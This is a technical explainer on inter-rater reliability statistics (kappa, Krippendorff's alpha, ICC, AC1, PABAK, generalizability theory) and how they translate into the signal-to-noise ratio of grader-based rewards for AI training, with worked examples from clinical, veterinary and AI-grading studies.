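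Alpha corrects for small samples by dividing by 69 instead of 70. Vanbelle and colleagues interpret this as drawing scores without replacement, so that no score is compared with itself. But *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (Hughes, 2022) shows that alpha still tends to be too low. Scores of the same response share a true score, so they are more alike than independent draws, and the spread of the whole pool understates the true-score variance. By Hughes's formula, the shortfall is about 5% with 16 responses and four graders, and 24% with four responses and 16 graders. In his simulations of these two designs, alpha was too low by up to almost 10% and about 30%, respectively.

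One remedy is to use the ordinary formula for the one-way ICC, with its "between" and "within" terms, which gives 0.771 for the teacher's ratings. This formula is not the least biased choice when many graders rate very few responses, but that design is unusual for checking a reward. With hundreds of responses, alpha and the ICC are practically the same.

The customary interval for alpha is a bigger problem for anyone who wants an SNR, because it is too narrow in small samples. In one of Hughes's examples, a radiologist graded 47 scans twice, with an alpha of 0.979. The customary method gives an interval from 0.950 to 1.000, which corresponds to an SNR from 19 to infinity. His improved method gives an interval from 0.923 to 0.994, which corresponds to an SNR from 12 to 166.

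### Coefficients with no SNR

Vanbelle (2017), in *Comparing dependent kappa coefficients obtained on multilevel data*, treats quadratic kappa as a measure of reliability but linear kappa only as a measure of agreement. Linear kappa compares average distances, which are proportional to standard deviations when scores are normal. Standard deviations don't add up the way variances do, so linear kappa can't be divided into a signal share and an error share.

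The same problem affects alpha if we replace squared distances with absolute ones. For normal scores it becomes:

alpha with absolute distance = 1 − √(1 − reliability)

The insurer's full-scale scores, with a reliability of 0.64, would have an alpha of 1 − 0.6 = 0.40, so the SNR formula would give 0.67 instead of the correct 1.78. *krippendorffsalpha* calls the switch to absolute values "disastrous" because it biases alpha downward. If the scores were exactly normal, one could recover the reliability from alpha, but scores on a four-point scale aren't normal.

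Alpha also has more specialised distances for ratio scales, circular scales and scales with two poles. The ratio-scale distance divides the difference between two scores by their sum before squaring, which puts a 1 and a 2 forty times as far apart as a 9 and a 10. With an arbitrary distance, alpha usually doesn't estimate any well-defined property of the population, so there is no true-score variance to put in the numerator of an SNR. It may still be a sensible description of agreement.

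Unordered labels need separate treatment. *A Linear Relationship between Correlation and Cohen's Kappa for Binary Data* (2024) reports that kappa is a linear function of the correlation for two categories, but may not be for more than two. Suppose two graders label 1,000 drafts by their main fault: none, legal error or factual error. Each grader gives these labels to 450, 450 and 100 drafts, respectively. Both choose "none" for the same 400 drafts, "legal error" for another 400 and "factual error" for only 20. Kappa is 0.69, which looks respectable.

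Kraemer shows that this overall kappa is a weighted average of separate kappas, each comparing one label with all the rest. Here they are 0.80 for "none", 0.80 for "legal error" and 0.11 for "factual error". If a draft earns 1 for having no fault and 0 otherwise, the reward has an SNR of about 4. If the developer penalises only factual errors, the SNR is about 0.13. The overall kappa converts to an SNR of 2.25, which is wrong for both rewards. Kraemer and Vanbelle therefore assess reliability one category at a time.

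### The reliability of a judgement and of a pass mark

A reviewer giving a draft a pass/fail mark often forms a finer judgement of how good it is, then passes it if it seems good enough. Vanbelle and colleagues distinguish the reliability of this underlying, or latent, judgement from the reliability of the recorded mark, which can be much lower.

The relationship is simple if the impressions are normally distributed and each reviewer passes the better half of the drafts. We can write the first reviewer's impression as X and the second's as ICC × X + √(1 − ICC²) × Y, where X and Y are independent standard normal variables. Each draft is then the point (X, Y) in the plane, and the points are spread evenly in all directions around the origin.

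The first reviewer passes every draft on one side of a straight line through the origin. The second does the same with another line, and the angle between the lines is arccos(ICC). The reviewers disagree about drafts that fall in either of the two wedges between the lines. Together the wedges take up 2 × arccos(ICC) of the full circle of 2π, so:

disagreement = arccos(ICC) / π

Since both reviewers pass half the drafts, they would disagree on half of them by chance. Kappa is therefore:

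kappa = 1 − 2 × arccos(ICC) / π = (2/π) × arcsin(ICC)

With an ICC of 0.80, the angle is 36.9 degrees, the reviewers disagree on 20.5% of drafts, and kappa is 0.59. The SNR is 4 for the impressions but 1.4 for the marks.

| ICC of the impressions | SNR | Kappa of the marks | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.59 | 1.4 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.71 | 2.5 |
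| 0.95 | 19 | 0.80 | 3.9 |

Kraemer notes that kappa is highest for a split at the median, and with an ICC of 0.80 and a pass rate of 10% it would be about 0.51. She also notes that an ICC of 0.70, which researchers usually accept for a numerical measure, can't produce a kappa above 0.494.

The formula also works in reverse. If the insurer's pass/fail marks came from normal impressions split at the median, a kappa of 0.60 implies an ICC of sin(0.60 × π/2) = 0.81 for the impressions and an SNR of 4.2. Training uses only the marks, so the SNR of the reward is 1.5, not 4.2.

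More accurate reviewers would raise kappa, and perfect reviewers would bring it to 1, but their pass/fail verdicts still wouldn't distinguish between drafts on the same side of the pass mark. In best-of-4 selection, a perfect grader who reports full scores gains 1.03 true-score SDs. A perfect grader who reports only whether a draft is in the better half gains 0.70, because the system has to choose at random among the drafts that pass. If the underlying ICC is 0.80, the gains are 0.92 with full scores and 0.62 with pass/fail verdicts. The second gain is slightly smaller than the 0.65 from the full scores of a grader with a reliability of 0.4.

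Adding reviewers can help even when making each reviewer more accurate would not. With an underlying ICC of 0.80, a draft half a true-score SD above the pass mark passes 84% of the time, and one a full SD above passes 98% of the time. The share of passes over many independent gradings therefore recovers the order of the drafts, but this requires grading each draft many times. Recording the full score in the first place is more efficient. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, ask researchers to avoid splitting continuous measurements whenever they can. In their simulations, studies that split a continuous measure into two groups needed substantially larger samples to detect the same effect.

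The advice doesn't apply to a property that is either present or absent, such as whether a draft cites the right clause. In that case, Kraemer argues, a finer scale lowers reliability. Her test for whether a property is truly yes-or-no is to grade each response many times and look at how often it passes. If the property is yes-or-no, the responses form two clusters, those that mostly pass and those that mostly fail. Repeated grading was rarely practical with doctors, but an AI grader can mark the same draft fifty times.

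### Conversion table

| Coefficient | Matching ICC | Conditions | Can it be converted to an SNR? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa, pass/fail | Two-way, absolute agreement, on 0/1 scores | More than about 20 responses | Yes, for the recorded marks |
| Scott's pi or Fleiss' kappa, pass/fail | One-way, on 0/1 scores | More than about 20 responses | Yes, for the recorded marks |
| Cohen's kappa, quadratic weights | Two-way, absolute agreement | Large batch; grades spaced like the rewards | Yes |
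| Alpha, squared distance | One-way | Large batch; otherwise compute the ICC directly | Yes |
| Alpha, match or mismatch, pass/fail | One-way, on 0/1 scores | Same as for squared distance | Yes, for the recorded marks |
| Kappa with linear weights, or alpha with absolute distance, three or more grades | None | | No |
| Alpha with ratio, circular or bipolar distance | None in general | | No |
| Unweighted kappa or alpha, three or more unordered labels | None overall; one for each label | Compare each label with all the others | Only label by label |
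| PABAK | None | | No |
| sin(kappa × π/2), pass/fail | ICC of the underlying impressions | Normal impressions, split at the median | Yes, but not for a pass/fail reward |

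## Which differences between graders count as noise?

Two reviewers can give the same draft different scores because one scores everything higher, or because they disagree about that draft in particular. Whether the first reviewer's general leniency matters to the insurer depends on which drafts that reviewer grades. The types of ICC treat this leniency differently, so one table of scores can yield several reliabilities and several SNRs.

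### Variance components

When every grader scores every response once, each score is a sum:

observed reward = overall mean + response effect + leniency + remainder

The response effect is how far the response's average over all graders lies from the overall mean. Leniency is how far the grader's average over all responses lies from that mean. The remainder is what is left of the score after subtracting the overall mean and both effects. Part of it is the grader's particular opinion of the response, which statisticians call the grader-by-response interaction. For example, reviewer A may dislike drafts that open with an apology, while reviewer B doesn't mind them. The rest is chance, such as the grader accidentally skipping a paragraph.

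The effects are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

variance of observed reward = response variance + leniency variance + remainder variance

The terms on the right are the variance components. Suppose they are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30, for a total of 1.

Brennan gives the usual way to estimate them. The responses' averages differ partly because the responses differ and partly because each average still contains some of the remainder, which we have to take out. The same goes for the graders' averages:

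response variance = variance of response averages − remainder variance / number of graders

leniency variance = variance of grader averages − remainder variance / number of responses

The remainder variance is the sum of the squared remainders divided by (responses − 1) × (graders − 1). In a small batch, the subtraction can give a negative variance, which analysts usually replace with zero.

### One-way, absolute-agreement and consistency ICCs

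Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass correlations*, gave guidelines for choosing among six forms of the ICC, which come from three statistical models, each with one version for a single grading and one for the average of several. McGraw and Wong (1996), in *Forming Inferences About Some Intraclass Correlation Coefficients*, reviewed the distinctions and used the labels "consistency" and "absolute agreement".

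The consistency ICC leaves leniency out altogether:

consistency ICC = response variance / (response variance + remainder variance)

In the example this is 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625, so the SNR is 1.67. The absolute-agreement ICC counts leniency as noise:

absolute-agreement ICC = response variance / (response variance + leniency variance + remainder variance)

This gives 0.50 / 1.00 = 0.50 and an SNR of 1.

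The one-way ICC is for data in which each response has its own graders. If a response gets a high score, the analyst can't tell whether its grader liked it or likes everything, so leniency and the remainder merge into one error term. The true value is again 0.50. But if the same two graders scored every response, the one-way formula tends to give a result that is too low, about 0.44 in this example. The formula is meant for data in which leniency spreads the responses' averages apart, which can't happen when every response has the same graders.

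Averaging three graders' scores divides the leniency and remainder variances by three, as in the Spearman–Brown formula. The consistency SNR rises to 5 and the absolute-agreement SNR to 3, giving ICCs of 0.83 and 0.75. A paper could therefore report an ICC as low as 0.50 or as high as 0.83 for the same three graders. If the reward will come from one grader, the averaged figures are too high, however many graders took part in the check.

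### How graders are assigned to responses

Group-relative training subtracts the mean reward of the prompt group from each reward. Suppose four drafts answer the same appeal and have true scores of 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. A reviewer who scores every draft 0.15 too high, and makes no other error, gives them 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. The mean is also 0.15 too high, so subtracting it gives the same results as the true scores would.

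If A grades the two weaker drafts and B the two stronger ones, the scores are 0.65, 0.75, 0.55 and 0.65. The second-worst draft now gets the highest advantage and the second-best gets the lowest. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a training module from the National Council on Measurement in Education, states the general rule that when each object of measurement has its own sample of conditions (here, graders), leniency adds as much error to comparisons between objects as to the absolute scores.

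| Use of the graders | What counts as noise | ICC | SNR, one grading | SNR, average of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same grader or panel scores the whole prompt group | Remainder | Consistency | 1.67 | 5 |
| A fresh grader or panel scores each response | Leniency and remainder | One-way or absolute agreement | 1 | 3 |
| The developer compares scores with a fixed pass mark | Leniency and remainder | Absolute agreement | 1 | 3 |

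The same choice applies to best-of-n selection. The data for the check can come from a different design than the one used in training. For example, a developer can have two reviewers score the same 100 drafts, estimate all three components, and then use the absolute-agreement ICC if training will assign reviewers at random.

Leniency cancels only if it adds the same amount to every response. It can't do this near the top of a scale, where a lenient reviewer may give full marks to two drafts that a stricter one would score differently. The problem is worse with pass/fail marks, because a lenient reviewer may pass all eight drafts in a group, and the group then produces no update. The consistency ICC can therefore overstate a grader's quality when rewards are pass/fail.

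### The obstetrician who disagreed with everyone

In the example from Vanbelle and colleagues, which uses hypothetical data, five obstetricians (A to E) had a kappa of 0.45 on 20 heart traces. This converts to an SNR of 0.8 (interval 0.3 to 2.0). Obstetrician E called 12 traces abnormal, while the others each called between 6 and 9 abnormal. Without E, kappa rises to 0.75 (interval 0.52 to 0.97) and the SNR rises to 3 (interval 1.1 to 32).

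Vanbelle and colleagues explain the low agreement with E by E's habit of calling traces abnormal nearly twice as often as the others. If so, E's trouble would be mostly leniency (or strictness), and comparing traces read by the same obstetrician would remove it. But their published counts and pairwise agreement rates are enough to work out the variance components, and these don't support the explanation:

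| Component | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Traces | 0.114 | 46% |
| Leniency | 0.010 | 4% |
| Remainder | 0.125 | 50% |

Not counting differences in leniency as noise raises the ICC only from 0.46 to 0.48, and the SNR from 0.84 to 0.91, because most of the disagreement is about which traces are abnormal. Obstetrician C called 9 of the 20 traces abnormal and E called 12, and they disagreed about 11. That is slightly more than if both had guessed at those rates. If E had merely had a lower threshold, they would have disagreed about only 3. Subtracting a group mean wouldn't help with this kind of disagreement.

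Dropping E from the calculation makes sense only if the developer also keeps such graders out of the training run. Otherwise the SNR of 3 describes a more consistent panel than the one that will assign the rewards. The coefficients also can't show who is right, and E may be the only one of the five who reads the traces correctly.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats a large difference between graders' averages as a reason to recalibrate or remove a grader, and large disagreement about particular items as a reason to review those items. For the obstetricians, reviewing the 11 disputed traces would be more useful than adjusting E's threshold.

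### Generalizability theory

An AI grader's score depends on which model does the grading, how the developer words the instructions, and chance in each run. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book, handles several such sources of error at once. It replaces the true score with a universe score, the average over all the conditions that the developer would accept as equally good. The developer has to specify those conditions. Rewording the instructions while keeping the same rubric creates another condition of the same measurement, but adding a criterion changes what the grader measures.

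A generalizability study, or G study, first collects scores under varied conditions and estimates a variance component for each source of variation and each interaction. A decision study, or D study, then uses these components to forecast the reliability of other designs without new data. It divides each component by the number of conditions the new design averages over. With three grader models, for instance, the variance from models disagreeing about particular responses is a third of what it would be with one.

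The Spearman–Brown formula can overstate how much adding raters improves reliability. In a Californian science assessment that Brennan analyses, students completed five practical tasks and raters scored the results. With one rater, the reliability was 0.70. Spearman–Brown predicts 0.82 for twice as many scores, but a second rater would raise reliability only to 0.72. Different students did well on different tasks, and having more people rate the same five tasks doesn't reduce that source of error. Ten tasks with one rater each would give 0.82.

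Repeated runs of an AI grader are much like extra raters in that assessment. To see why, we have to split the remainder of 0.30 from the earlier example. Suppose 0.20 of it is the graders' stable opinions of particular responses, which they would repeat in any run, and 0.10 is chance. If one grader scores every response twice, the two sets of scores share the response variance and that grader's stable opinions:

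rerun reliability = (0.50 + 0.20) / (0.50 + 0.20 + 0.10) = 0.875

The SNR is at most 1.67 between different graders, although it appears to be 7. Brennan derives the same result for human raters who score the same work on two occasions. The ICCs in *The Coin Flip Judge?* were also of this kind.

A developer can easily increase agreement between reruns by setting the grader's temperature, which controls how much chance enters its choice of words, close to zero. Kishore (2026) points out in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* that this does not reduce differences between models or wordings.

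### A worked forecast for an AI grader

Kishore gives a full example with simulated scores, which illustrate the method and are not estimates for any real model. The responses are 120 emails in which learners of English ask a professor for more time. Three AI models each score every email from 0 to 5, five times with each of four wordings of the same rubric, for 7,200 scores in all.

| Source | Variance | Share |
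|---|---|---|
| Responses | 1.089 | 67.5% |
| Leniency of wordings | 0.053 | 3.3% |
| Leniency of models | 0.077 | 4.8% |
| Wordings disagree about particular responses | 0.052 | 3.2% |
| Models disagree about particular responses | 0.154 | 9.5% |
| Leniency of particular model–wording pairs | 0.009 | 0.5% |
| Model–wording pairs disagree about particular responses | 0.072 | 4.5% |
| Differences between runs, and residual | 0.108 | 6.7% |

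For any one combination of model and wording, Krippendorff's alpha across the five runs was about 0.93, which converts to an SNR of about 13. This SNR counts as signal any consistent tendency of that combination to score particular items higher or lower than other combinations do. If those tendencies count as noise, the error variance in a single score is 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108 = 0.386, and the SNR is 1.089 / 0.386 = 2.8. If differences in leniency also count as noise, the error variance is 0.525 and the SNR is 2.1.

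The forecasts below leave leniency out, as suits a prompt group in which the same models and wordings score every response.

| Wordings × models × runs | Gradings per response | Reliability | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 2.8 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 3.6 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 5.1 |
| 1 × 3 × 1 | 3 | 0.87 | 6.7 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 7.4 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 13.7 |
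| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | 0.94 | 15.1 |

Five runs of one model with one wording reduce error variance less than one run each of three models. Even unlimited reruns of that one model would leave an error variance of 0.278 and an SNR of only 3.9.

Whether a model's stable grading tendencies count as noise depends on what the developer wants to know. If the developer cares only about the three models used, and not about how a fourth would grade, those tendencies are part of the universe score. In Kishore's terms the models are then fixed, and the reliability of the 4 × 3 × 1 design rises from 0.93 to 0.98. A training run usually has one fixed AI grader, so the rerun SNR of 13 measures how consistently that grader rewards what it favors. The model in training will learn the grader's tendencies, including the odd ones. A developer who wants to know how closely the rewards match those that other acceptable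 graders would give needs the figure of 2.8.

### Studies with real AI graders

Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, used real essays. Thirty American college students each wrote two stories and two emails in Chinese. Two trained people and seven AI models, from ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored them from 0 to 6. Adding up the published components for essays on the same task gives a split like the one at the start of this section:

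| Graders and task | Responses | Leniency | Remainder | SNR without leniency | SNR with leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, stories | 0.379 | 0.091 | 0.127 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| AI models, stories | 0.475 | 0.106 | 0.405 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| People, emails | 0.801 | 0.100 | 0.142 | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| AI models, emails | 0.778 | 0.188 | 0.417 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

The AI models disagreed about particular essays roughly three times as much as the people did. Leniency made up about 40% of the error between people but only 20 to 30% of the error between models. Having one person grade a whole prompt group, instead of a different person for each response, would therefore raise the SNR by about 70%. The same change for AI models would raise it by 26% on stories and 45% on emails.

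These models are several generations old, so the ordering of people and models may no longer hold. Two people are also too few to estimate human leniency well. Song and colleagues also found that adding graders can make an average worse. On the emails, the average of one person and two AI models was less reliable than the average of one person and one AI model, because the second model reduced the weight of the more reliable human score.

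Messing had three AI models judge 141 responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, using several wordings and repeated runs. Differences between the models' averages accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreement about particular items accounted for 16.7%. Another 12.4% arose because wordings shifted the models' averages by different amounts. The overall effect of wording accounted for less than 0.5%.

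These shares describe the uncertainty of the benchmark's average score, so it would be a mistake to convert them into the SNR of a reward. Differences between responses are a source of error in the average, but they are the signal in a reward. Averaging over many gradings also reduced the differences between runs to less than 0.5% of the total, although Messing notes that they are large for individual items. A response in training usually gets one grading, so its reward contains all of that run-to-run noise.

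A second experiment by Messing is closer to the training case because it concerns single decisions. AI models judged which chatbot answer was better in each of 4,676 pairs that people had already voted on. Averaging ratings over three models and five wordings, instead of using one model, raised agreement with the human votes from 67.0% to 72.5%. When the models compared the two answers directly, agreement rose less, from 68.3% to 69.6%.

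In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) studied sixteen AI models' ratings of transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons. They applied generalizability theory to the squared gap between each rating and how much the teacher's students went on to learn. The choice of model and prompting strategy reliably accounted for only 15% of that squared gap. A G study of the ratings alone would have measured how much the models differed, but not the errors they shared.

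### Designing the check

A G study can't estimate a source of error that doesn't vary in its data, which NCME calls "the problem of one". To separate the effects of models, wordings and runs, the developer needs at least two of each, which means at least eight gradings per response. That is affordable for a pilot batch. In Messing's safety data, using three models and three wordings with a single run took nine gradings per item and cut the standard error by 49% compared with one grading. Using five wordings and eight runs took 120 gradings per item and reduced the error by only another 5%.

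Two or three conditions are enough to show that a source of variation exists but not to measure it well. Kishore's estimate of 0.077 for the leniency of models rests on three models, and its 95% interval runs from 0.020 to 4.136. Extra wordings are easy to add, and Kishore recommends six to ten. Suitable models are harder to find, so developers may have to treat the ones they use as fixed and limit their claims to those models.

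## Why does kappa fall when almost all responses are good or almost all are bad?

The kappa of pass/fail marks depends on the share of good responses in the batch as well as on the graders. *High agreement but low kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) described two results of this dependence, now known as the paradoxes of kappa. The tables below come from *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014), which modelled them on the 1990 examples. We can read each row as the marks that two of the insurer's reviewers, A and B, gave to 100 drafts.

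The first paradox is that kappa can be low although agreement is high:

| Batch | Both pass | Only A passes | Only B passes | Both fail | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 40 | 9 | 6 | 45 | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| Mostly passes | 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 85% | 78% | 0.32 |

In the second batch, A passes 90 drafts and B passes 85, so they would agree on 78% by chance. At most, they could agree on 22 percentage points more than that, and they achieve 7. In a more extreme example, both reviewers pass the same 90 drafts and disagree about the other 10, so they never fail the same draft. They agree 90% of the time, but kappa is −0.05.

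The second paradox is that kappa can be higher when the reviewers' pass rates differ:

| Pass rates of A and B | Both pass | Only A passes | Only B passes | Both fail | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 70% | 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 60% | 54% | 0.13 |
| 60% and 30% | 25 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 60% | 46% | 0.26 |

B's mark is a poor guide to A's in the first row, although most people would expect the reviewers there to be the more reliable pair because their pass rates are similar. A passes 64% of the drafts that B passes and 50% of those that B fails. In the second row, the figures are 83% and 50%. The covariance of the two sets of marks is 0.03 in the first row and 0.07 in the second.

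Kappa is higher in the second row because most of the disagreements go in the same direction. For a fixed agreement rate, such disagreements leave the two sets of marks with more in common. The difference in leniency still lowers kappa, which would be 0.31 in that row without it.

### The left eyes of sixty dogs

Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, found the first paradox in real examinations. Two veterinary ophthalmologists graded an abnormality in the eyes of 60 dogs, and the grades determined whether an eye counted as fit for breeding. Both examiners accepted 52 of the left eyes, both rejected one, and they disagreed about seven. Agreement was 88%, but kappa was only 0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.38. When the researchers changed the data so that the examiners agreed on 27 acceptances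 and 26 rejections and still disagreed about seven eyes, kappa rose to 0.77.

The examiners also differed in strictness. One rejected two left eyes and the other rejected seven. With those totals, kappa could not have exceeded 0.41 even if the stricter examiner had rejected both eyes that the other rejected.

Kappa can be high even when the batch is skewed. The examiners accepted around 90% of the right eyes too, but they disagreed about only one of 58, and kappa was 0.91. Errors lower kappa most when they are numerous compared with the rare cases.

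The figure of 0.77 would hold for a balanced group of dogs only if these examiners still disagreed about 12% of the eyes, which depends on the kinds of errors they make.

### Kappa as a function of the base rate

Suppose every response is truly good or truly bad, and a share b of them, called the base rate, is good. Two graders have the same false-positive rate (the chance of passing a bad response) and the same false-negative rate (the chance of failing a good one). Their errors are independent given whether the response is good.

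Youden's J is one minus the sum of the two error rates. It is also the difference between a good response's chance of passing and a bad one's, so it is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose marks have nothing to do with quality. The overall pass rate is:

q = false-positive rate + b × J

In Kraemer's model, kappa is the variance of the responses' pass probabilities divided by the total variance of the marks, q × (1 − q). There are only two pass probabilities here, one for good responses and one for bad, and they are J apart. Their variance is b × (1 − b) × J², so:

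kappa = b × (1 − b) × J² / (q × (1 − q))

*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) derives an equivalent formula for graders who make both kinds of error equally often.

Suppose both error rates are 10%. The graders agree if both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so agreement is 82% at every base rate. The error variance of a mark is always 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The signal variance, however, depends on the base rate:

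| Base rate | Pass rate | Agreement | Signal variance | Error variance | Kappa | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 82% | 0.160 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 1.8 |
| 0.20 | 0.26 | 82% | 0.102 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 1.1 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 82% | 0.058 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 82% | 0.030 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 82% | 0.006 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The kappas match those in Gwet's *Inter-Rater Reliability* (2002) for the same error rates. The graders are equally accurate in every row, but each batch has less variation for them to detect than the one before. In the balanced batch, 90% of the responses that pass are good. That share falls to 32% when 5% of the batch is good, and to 8% when 1% is good.

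If 95% of the responses are good, kappa is again 0.25, and two thirds of the responses that *fail* are good. The results at 5% and 95% are symmetric because the two error rates are equal. By contrast, a grader with 1% false positives and 10% false negatives has a kappa of 0.73 when 5% of responses are good and 0.30 when 95% are. The error rate on the more common kind of response matters most because most of the errors come from that kind.

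To reach a kappa of 0.6, which corresponds to an SNR of 1.5, a grader that errs equally often on good and bad responses can be wrong at most about 11% of the time on a balanced batch. That limit falls to about 3% at a base rate of 5%, and to about 0.6% at a base rate of 1%. Averaging several gradings per response also raises the SNR. With error rates of 10% and a base rate of 5%, averaging five independent gradings raises it from 0.34 to 1.7.

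### The same marks from very different graders

Anyone with a pass rate and a kappa may be tempted to run the formula backwards and find the error rates. This doesn't work. Suppose the insurer's two reviewers mark 1,000 drafts. They both pass 50, both fail 770, and disagree about 180, with 90 disagreements in each direction. The pass rate is 0.14 and kappa is 0.25. All the graders in this table would be expected to produce exactly those marks:

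| Truly good drafts | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Share of passes that are good | Kappa on a balanced batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 10.5% | 0% | 28% | 0.81 |
| 5% | 10% | 10% | 32% | 0.64 |
| 14% | 7% | 43% | 57% | 0.29 |
| 39% | 0% | 64% | 100% | 0.22 |

The marks cannot show whether the reviewers recognise every good draft or miss nearly two thirds of them. There are three unknowns (the base rate and the two error rates), but the marks give only two independent numbers, the pass rate and kappa, which together determine the agreement rate. *The Meaning of Kappa* (Guggenmoos-Holzmann, 1996) makes the same count for a related model, in which a grader is sure about some cases and guesses the rest.

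The dogs' eyes present the same difficulty. Suppose 10% of the left eyes are truly unfit, and each examiner wrongly rejects 4% of the fit eyes and misses 61% of the unfit ones. The formula gives 88% agreement and a kappa of 0.16, close to the real result. If half the eyes were unfit, the same examiners would agree on only 72% of them, and kappa would be 0.18. If the examiners instead made each kind of error about 6% of the time, kappa on the balanced group would be 0.77. Kowalska and colleagues held agreement fixed to isolate the effect of the base rate, so their 0.77 illustrates the arithmetic and doesn't predict how the examiners would do on a balanced group.

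Grading each response a third time supplies the missing equation if the errors are independent. The four kinds of grader in the table would give three passes to about 41, 37, 27 and 18 of the 1,000 drafts. In a batch of 100 drafts, the expected counts would be about 4, 4, 3 and 2, which are too close to tell the graders apart.

In Guggenmoos-Holzmann's example, one pathologist read 70 prostate biopsies three times. The usual kappa was 0.79. In a model that used the third reading, the estimated share of biopsies on which the pathologist was consistently sure was 0.65, with a standard error of 0.20. Kappa equals that share only if guesses are positive as often as confident readings are. The data contradicted this assumption, since an estimated 18% of the guesses were positive, compared with 64% of the confident readings.

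### Is the fall an artefact?

Critics of kappa regard its fall on skewed batches as an artefact of the correction for chance. Reviewers may pass nearly every draft because they correctly see that nearly every draft is good. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* objects that kappa does not account for this expertise. Kappa also computes chance agreement as though graders guessed every time, which poorly describes how people grade. Gwet considers it common sense that accurate graders should have a high coefficient whether the trait is rare or common.

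Critics have proposed several replacements. PABAK, the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, is twice the agreement rate minus one. Gwet's AC1 keeps the form of kappa but changes the term for chance agreement:

AC1 = (agreement rate − 2q(1 − q)) / (1 − 2q(1 − q))

Gwet reasons that graders can agree by chance only if at least one of them guesses, and that they then agree half the time. If everyone guessed, the pass rate would be about 50%, so a pass rate far from 50% suggests little guessing. Gwet estimates the share of guesswork as q(1 − q) divided by its maximum of 0.25. Since guessing leads to agreement half the time, chance agreement is half that share, which is the 2q(1 − q) in the formula.

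Defenders of kappa reply that reliability ought to fall when the items being rated differ little. Kraemer took this view in 1979, and Werner Vach defended it in 2005. Vanbelle and colleagues explain the first paradox the same way.

Critics who object that accurate graders get a low kappa are asking about the graders' error rates, while defenders of kappa are asking how much signal the marks contain in this particular batch.

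PABAK is better than kappa for estimating the error rate, provided that a grader makes both kinds of error equally often. PABAK then equals J² at every base rate. In the example with 10% errors, PABAK is always 0.64, which gives a J of 0.8 and the correct error rate of 10%, while kappa varies from 0.64 to 0.07. AC1 is also fairly stable for these graders, rising from 0.64 on a balanced batch to 0.78 at a base rate of 1%.

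But nobody can tell from two graders' marks whether the two error rates are equal. PABAK is 0.64 and AC1 is 0.76 for every grader in the table of 1,000 drafts, including those who miss 64% of the good drafts. A developer who inferred an error rate of 10% from the PABAK could be badly wrong. PABAK also adds no information to the agreement rate, which Vanbelle and colleagues point out is easier to interpret.

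Kappa does better at measuring the signal in the batch. If the graders' errors are independent, √kappa is the correlation between a grader's marks and the truth. This correlation is 0.50 for all four kinds of grader in the table, although their error rates differ widely. In *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient*, Thompson and Walter (1988) reached a more general conclusion by a different route, that kappa can indicate validity as well as reliability under certain circumstances. They warn that the two graders' errors may not be independent, in which case this interpretation fails.

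### Why PABAK and AC1 can't give an SNR

On a skewed batch, a developer may see a low kappa, switch to AC1 as critics advise, and put the result into the SNR formula. For graders with error rates of 10%, this happens:

| Base rate | True SNR | "SNR" from PABAK | "SNR" from AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

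The last row has no good drafts, so every pass is a mistake and the reward has no signal. AC1 is still 0.78, and the SNR computed from it is the highest in the table.

Kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected between unrelated marks. AC1 instead compares it with the expected *disagreement*, as Vach and Gerke (2023) point out in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. Two graders who each passed a share q of the responses at random would disagree on a share 2q(1 − q) of them. This share is small on a skewed batch, so AC1 subtracts little. For a fixed agreement rate, AC1 rises as the pass rate moves away from 50%, while kappa falls. Vach and Gerke therefore advise against applying kappa's verbal labels, such as "substantial", to AC1.

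The choice of coefficient can also change which task looks hardest. *Navigating the Spectrum* (2024) compared an AI system's findings on chest X-rays with those of radiologists. Agreement was lowest for fractures when measured by kappa (0.39), but lowest for pneumonia when measured by PABAK and AC1. According to the study, a drawback of PABAK is that it treats every condition as though half the patients had it, which is false for most conditions.

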